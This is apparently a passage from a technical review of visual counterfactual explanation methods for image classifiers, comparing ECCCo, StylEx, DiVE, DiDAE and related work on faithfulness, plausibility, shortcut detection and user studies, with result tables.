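$$\text{plausible: } x' \sim p(x \mid t) \qquad\qquad \text{faithful: } x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid t)$$

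Here $p$ is the distribution of real images of class $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the distribution that the classifier's weights $\theta$ imply. A plausible 7 looks like a real 7, while a faithful 7 looks like what the classifier has learned to classify as a 7, which may be very different.

### Using the classifier's own energy

A classifier doesn't produce images, so Altmeyer and colleagues need another way to find out what $p_\theta$ looks like. They use the logit, the raw score that a network computes for each class before converting the scores to probabilities. The energy of an image, $E_\theta(x \mid t)$, is the negative of its logit for class $t$, and images with lower energy count as more likely. To draw samples, they start from a random image and repeat

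$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla E_\theta(x_j \mid t) + \epsilon_j r_j$$

where $\epsilon_j$ sets the step size and $r_j$ is random noise. Each step moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise keeps all the samples from ending in the same place.

Their counterfactual method, ECCCo, puts the energy directly into the search objective:

$$\ell(f(x'), t) + \lambda_1 d(x, x') + \lambda_2 E_\theta(x' \mid t) + \lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

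The first two terms are the usual classification loss and distance. The classification loss hardly changes once the target probability is close to 1, but the energy term keeps rewarding a higher logit. The last term, $\Omega$, penalizes images for which the classifier's prediction is uncertain. It uses conformal prediction, which calibrates the classifier on held-out data and then returns the set of all plausible labels for an image. The penalty grows with the size of this set. ECCCo doesn't need a generator.

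Altmeyer and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the average distance from a counterfactual to samples drawn from the classifier, and implausibility as its average distance to real examples of the target class. Lower scores are better on both. California Housing is a table of house-price data. A joint energy model is a classifier that also learns to generate examples of each class.

| Data and classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
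|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing, ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| California Housing, joint energy models | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, simple network | Wachter and colleagues | 0.247 | 0.344 |
| | REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| | ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 |
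| MNIST, convolutional network | Wachter and colleagues | 0.249 | 0.335 |
| | REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| | ECCCo | 0.248 | 0.387 |

For the ordinary networks on California Housing, ECCCo produced the most faithful counterfactuals, but they were much less realistic than those from the other methods. For the joint energy models, its counterfactuals were both more faithful and more realistic than those from Wachter and colleagues' method. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned plausible explanations of the data.

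The MNIST results support this less well. The unfaithfulness scores differ by about 2% at most, while ECCCo's realism is clearly the worst for both networks. REVISE is as faithful as ECCCo for the convolutional network and for the joint energy models, so by this measure a generator doesn't always make an explanation less faithful. The measure also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo minimises the same energy that determines where the samples lie.

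A more basic problem is that an ordinary classifier's predictions don't determine its energy. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount $c(x)$ to every logit changes an image's energy but not its probabilities. Two classifiers that give every image the same probabilities can therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals. Training a joint energy model constrains $c(x)$, but ordinary training doesn't, so the definition makes more sense for joint energy models than for ordinary classifiers, which need it more.

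Samples from an ordinary classifier may not help a reader much either. The images that Salvatore and colleagues' standard network classified as cats with high confidence looked mostly like noise, so a faithful counterfactual for "cat" may look like noise too.

Chowdhury and colleagues use the classifier's internal features instead of energy. The boundary between two classes is flat in the last layer, so they treat it as a mirror. They move the image's features straight through the boundary to their reflection on the other side, where the two classes have swapped probabilities, and a trained network turns each point along the way into an image. The path therefore depends on the classifier's boundary. But the images a person sees still depend on a generator, because the researchers train that network with a discriminator to make its images look real.

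### Signals the generator cannot draw

If a classifier relies on fine texture or a watermark that the generator can't reproduce, a latent search can't show that reliance. *Explaining in Style* (2021) tested this with classifiers of eye scans, leaves, animals and faces. Its method, StylEx, searches for individual coordinates of a StyleGAN2 that affect the classifier's output, then tries to flip the decision by changing up to ten of them.

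With a generator trained in the standard way, this flipped none of the decisions about diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, because the generator had learned to produce only healthy retinas. StylEx therefore gives the generator the classifier's output during training and penalises reconstructions that the classifier scores differently from the original. With these changes, the method flipped the decisions for 100% of the retinal images. The share rose from 58% to 91% for diseased and healthy leaves and from 19% to 67% for species of wild cat, but stayed almost the same for the age and gender of faces. *Explaining in Style* attributes the large effects on leaves and retinas to subtle disease signs confined to small areas.

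If the search can't flip the classifier's decision, the user can at least tell that something is missing. It is worse if the search succeeds by changing some other feature. Boreiko and colleagues' classifiers recognised Granny Smith apples partly by a photo agency's watermark. A generator that couldn't draw the watermark might still reach "Granny Smith" by making the apple greener, and the result would look like a good explanation even though it left out the watermark.

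The results for ECCCo include a small example of lost information. A variant, ECCCo+, searches only along the main directions in which the images vary. For the simple MNIST network, this restriction lowered implausibility from 0.420 to 0.306 but raised unfaithfulness from 0.243 to 0.246. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that vulnerable networks may be particularly sensitive to the variation it leaves out.

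A generator trained together with the classifier, as in StylEx, could get the required output from the classifier by adding invisible noise, as Chowdhury and colleagues' network did before they changed its training. People could recognise most of the changes that StylEx made, so this doesn't seem to have been a serious problem there.

### Traits that change together

A generator learns which traits go together in its training data. If most blond people in the data wear make-up, a search for blond hair may add make-up even if the classifier ignores make-up. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* attributes many unintended changes in counterfactuals to such correlations.

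In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues measured how closely the changes in counterfactuals match a classifier's real bias. They used two smile classifiers, one trained on a version of CelebA in which the men smiled and the women didn't, and the other on an unbiased version. They then used a separate network to measure how often the counterfactuals changed the person's apparent gender. The table compares these rates with a direct estimate of each classifier's bias. DiVE is the paper's own method, xGEM+ is an improved version of an earlier latent search by Joshi and colleagues, and Progressive Exaggeration uses a GAN.

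| Classifier and target | Estimated bias | xGEM+ | Progressive Exaggeration | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, to smiling | 75% | 29% | 12% | 22% |
| Biased, to not smiling | 67% | 33% | 35% | 36% |
| Unbiased, to smiling | 4% | 13% | 7% | 10% |
| Unbiased, to not smiling | 0% | 15% | 8% | 7% |

All three methods changed gender too often for the unbiased classifier, which would lead a user to suspect a bias that is hardly there. For the biased classifier, they showed at most about half of the bias. One likely reason is that a search can stop as soon as the decision flips. If a smile alone flips it, the search can leave the person's gender unchanged, even though the classifier also uses gender.

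The rates for the unbiased classifier provide a baseline. When DiVE changed a face to "not smiling", the apparent gender also changed in 36% of cases for the biased classifier and 7% for the unbiased one, so most of the 36% must come from the classifier. Joshi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with two hair classifiers and one VAE. This comparison isn't possible with only one classifier and one generator.

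### Differences that exist before the edit

Inversion can change an image before the search begins. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) measured this on brain scans from ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. The task was to show what a person's scan would look like with larger ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the brain. The paper compared a method that inverts the scan with one that doesn't.

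| Measure | With inversion | Without inversion |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS distance from the original before any edit | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Median LPIPS distance after the edit | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| Share of the requested enlargement achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| LPIPS distance after making and undoing the edit | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Unstable results | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

Inversion more than doubled the initial error but also achieved almost twice as much of the requested change. In both methods, the initial error was about a third of the median change after the edit, so avoiding inversion didn't make the intended change much easier to distinguish. Avoiding inversion helped most clearly when the edit was undone, because the inversion method then ended up further from the original than it had been after a typical edit. The experiment didn't explain a classifier, but a latent counterfactual that starts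 from a reconstruction also mixes reconstruction error with the intended change.

Reconstruction errors don't always affect the classifier. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images with a text-guided diffusion model, reports that a classifier's logits were almost the same for the original and reconstructed images. A clinician could still mistake the errors for part of the explanation. Showing the unedited reconstruction next to the original and the counterfactual would help prevent this.

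Some newer methods can remove the error. Bender and colleagues use a form of diffusion inversion that stores the noise needed at every denoising step, so replaying the steps without an edit returns the original image exactly. The standard deterministic inversion keeps only the final noisy image and loses fine detail.

### What users usually want to know

The two classifiers from the start of this section give the same label to every real point. Someone who only uses them on real data mainly needs to know that $x_1$ decides the outcome, and the latent counterfactual shows this for both. It leaves out the weight of 10, but no real input would reveal that weight either.

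The best defence of realistic counterfactuals is that people usually ask how a classifier behaves on images like those it will receive, and the generator keeps the explanation near such images. This defence fails when the generator leaves out something that occurs in real images, such as a watermark. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* therefore distinguishes counterfactual explanation from image editing. An image editor should produce a good picture, but if a classifier relies on the background, an explanation has to show that it does.

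Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, provide some indirect support for the defence. They trained new classifiers on plausible counterfactuals labelled with their target classes, which were wrong for the original images. These classifiers still recognised ordinary images accurately and relied less on spurious correlations, meaning features that happen to go with a class in the training data but don't define it. Plausible counterfactuals therefore contain useful information about the target class, but that information could come from whatever made them plausible rather than from the original classifier.

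### How DiVE looked for shortcuts

The most practical evidence for the defence is that latent counterfactuals have exposed faults in classifiers. Rodríguez and colleagues designed DiVE in 2021 to find such faults. They argued that adding a smile to explain a smile classifier is trivial because it tells a developer nothing new. A counterfactual is more useful if it changes something other than the smile, such as hair colour, and the classifier wrongly changes its answer.

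DiVE encodes a face with a VAE whose training encourages each latent coordinate to control a different trait. It then searches for several changes to the code at once, and penalises changes that point in similar directions. To avoid trivial answers, it estimates how strongly each coordinate affects the classifier with the Fisher information matrix

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_z \ln p(y \mid z)\,\nabla_z \ln p(y \mid z)^\top\big]$$

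where $p(y \mid z)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $y$ for the decoded image. A large diagonal entry means that the coordinate has a strong influence. Rodríguez and colleagues use the matrix to divide the coordinates into groups that affect the classifier together, and search each group separately. The obvious trait then tends to stay in one group, while the other searches have to find something else.

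A result counted as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's prediction but not that of a separate, more broadly trained network. For a classifier of youth, 51% of the results from DiVE's best version were non-trivial, compared with 19% for xGEM+ and 5% for Progressive Exaggeration. These non-trivial results are very close to what Stutz and colleagues call on-manifold adversarial examples. DiVE treats them as explanations because they show a developer which irrelevant trait can cause the classifier to make a mistake.

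Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that DiVE needs a latent space that separates traits well, and that a generator trained on biased data may produce biased counterfactuals. DiVE worked on letters its VAE had never seen, so the generator didn't need exactly the same data as the classifier.

### The disentangled diffusion autoencoder

In January 2026, Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, presented a faster way to change one trait at a time. Their method, DiDAE, doesn't search by gradient. It uses a foundation model, a large network trained for general use, to turn the image into a vector $z$. It also needs a dictionary of directions $v_k$ in that vector space, ideally one for each trait. To explain a classifier, it fits a linear approximation $w^\top z$ to the classifier's score, then changes the vector by

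$$\delta = -\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k$$

The vector has changed only along $v_k$, and its new score is $w^\top(z + \delta) = -w^\top z$, so the approximate decision flips. A diffusion model then turns the new vector into an image, using a noise code from the original photograph to preserve the pose, background and other details.

Bender and Morik tested it on a version of CelebA in which hair colour and gender were aligned in 98% of the training images, so a classifier for blond hair could rely on gender instead. To correct the classifier, a teacher, which can be a person or another network, looks for counterfactuals that flip the decision without changing the hair. These go into the training data with their original labels, and further training teaches the classifier to ignore whatever else changed. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*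 (2025) uses the same procedure and includes a teacher that decides at random, to check that any improvement comes from the teacher's judgement rather than from the extra images.

For a linear classifier on top of CLIP, the correction raised the average accuracy across the four combinations of hair colour and gender from 55.0% to 72.3%. For an ordinary ResNet-18, it removed about 20% of the remaining error. The best competing method, SCE, removed 23%, but DiDAE made about 12 counterfactuals per second and SCE made one every 50 seconds. 42% of DiDAE's counterfactuals changed the predictions of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it, compared with 92% of SCE's. Bender and Morik suggest that edits that leave the range of real images and detail lost during inversion may explain the gap.

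If $v_k$ barely affects the score, the denominator in the formula for $\delta$ is close to zero and the edit becomes far too large. An extended version from October 2026, by Bender and colleagues, instead moves each trait only to the edge of the range found in real images and uses the more exact inversion. On the blond-hair task, this version removed 35.5% of the remaining error, averaged over four runs, compared with 23.4% for a single run of SCE.

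SCE still had the higher flip rate, but Bender and colleagues found that it often painted masks and textures onto faces. Such changes can fool two networks at once, so a high flip rate doesn't fully rule them out. The researchers therefore prefer to judge counterfactuals by whether they improve a classifier on real images, because meaningless patterns shouldn't do that. This is a good test of usefulness, but the result also depends on the teacher and doesn't show whether each image explains the classifier accurately.

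The extended method also found a previously unreported shortcut in a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs of freight and passenger cars. It counted how often an edit along each of the 6,144 directions in a public dictionary flipped the real classifier's prediction. The direction for rail tracks ranked second, after one that changed the car body. The classifier also classified empty tracks as a freight car. Correcting this shortcut raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, so the shortcut had a modest effect on real photographs. Many of the edits also redrew the whole scene instead of just adding rails.

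Edits had to be checked on the real classifier, because the linear approximation was often wrong. In a test with fireboats, edits along a direction labelled "hertfordshire" flipped the approximation's prediction 309 times, but only four of those edits also flipped the real classifier's prediction. For a water jet that Bender and colleagues had planted as a shortcut, 92 of 444 did.

Several counterfactuals for one image can show more than a single one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends a set of counterfactuals that each change only one concept and together cover everything the classifier uses. Such a set would also help with the biased smile classifier, where a single successful edit often didn't show that the classifier used gender.

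### Do people learn what the model uses?

Even an accurate counterfactual is of little use if people misread it. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this with pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky, whose legs point inwards, and Stretchy, whose legs point outwards. They also made colour and block shape correlate with the type of animal, and changed one trait at a time to measure how much each affected the classifier.

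They recruited 240 people with no previous experience of these animals and gave each person one of three types of explanation. One group saw counterfactuals, another saw a simple grid of images sorted by the classifier's score, and the third saw concepts, which highlight image regions that the classifier responds to in similar ways. Participants then judged whether each of five traits was relevant to the classifier. After exclusions, 62 people remained in the counterfactual group and 71 in the grid group.

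| Trait | Correct answer | Correct with the grid | Correct with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All traits | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals did help people notice the legs and the colour bias, which was hard to see in the grid. But they made people more likely to think the background mattered. The group that saw concepts did much worse, with 32% correct.

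The counterfactuals had changed the background slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.045, compared with 0.662 for leg position and 0.440 for colour. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing the change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and nine thought the change was too small to matter.

A separate generator can't have caused this, because the classifier was an invertible network. Sixt and colleagues could change its features directly and run the same network backwards to get the image. The background also had some effect on the classifier. Changing it flipped 2.6% of predictions, though in no consistent direction, compared with 3.9% for block shape. Some participants who gave the "wrong" answer may therefore have noticed a real but unsystematic sensitivity.

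*Explaining in Style* also includes a user study, but its main task was to match animated changes that showed the same trait, which people did correctly 92% to 98% of the time with StylEx. Sixt and colleagues object that such tasks test only whether people can recognise a change, not whether they understand the classifier. The ophthalmologists' ratings of realism have the same limitation. Newer methods produce much better images than those in Sixt and colleagues' study, but this doesn't necessarily help people understand a classifier. In October 2026, Bender and colleagues still listed the lack of a blinded human study as a gap in their evaluation.

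### Choosing a counterfactual by purpose

Someone refused a loan needs advice they can follow. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) work on this problem for models that predict a number, such as a credit score. They train an encoder to keep only the characteristics unrelated to the prediction, then combine these with the desired outcome to produce a new profile that should still resemble the applicant. They warn that searching in latent space doesn't guarantee a small number of changes, so realistic advice can still be impractical. An applicant who suspects discrimination instead needs a test of whether changing a protected trait alone would flip the decision, even if the resulting profile is rare.

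The changes that matter to a clinician are those that could appear in a real patient's scan. Faint noise designed to fool the network is very unlikely to occur by chance, so it is reasonable to leave it out. The generator does have to be able to draw pacemakers and hospital-specific marks, because these appear in real scans.

A security audit can't assume that inputs will look natural, because an attacker can choose any pixel values the system accepts. *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) audits classifiers by using a GAN to search for images that best balance looking real, fooling the classifier and changing little from the original. This can reveal realistic failures, but an auditor who used only this method would miss the faint noise that a plain pixel search finds almost immediately. The noise that makes the classifier call the dark-haired face blond would hardly ever occur unless someone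 added it, which is why a clinician would ignore it and an auditor would report it.
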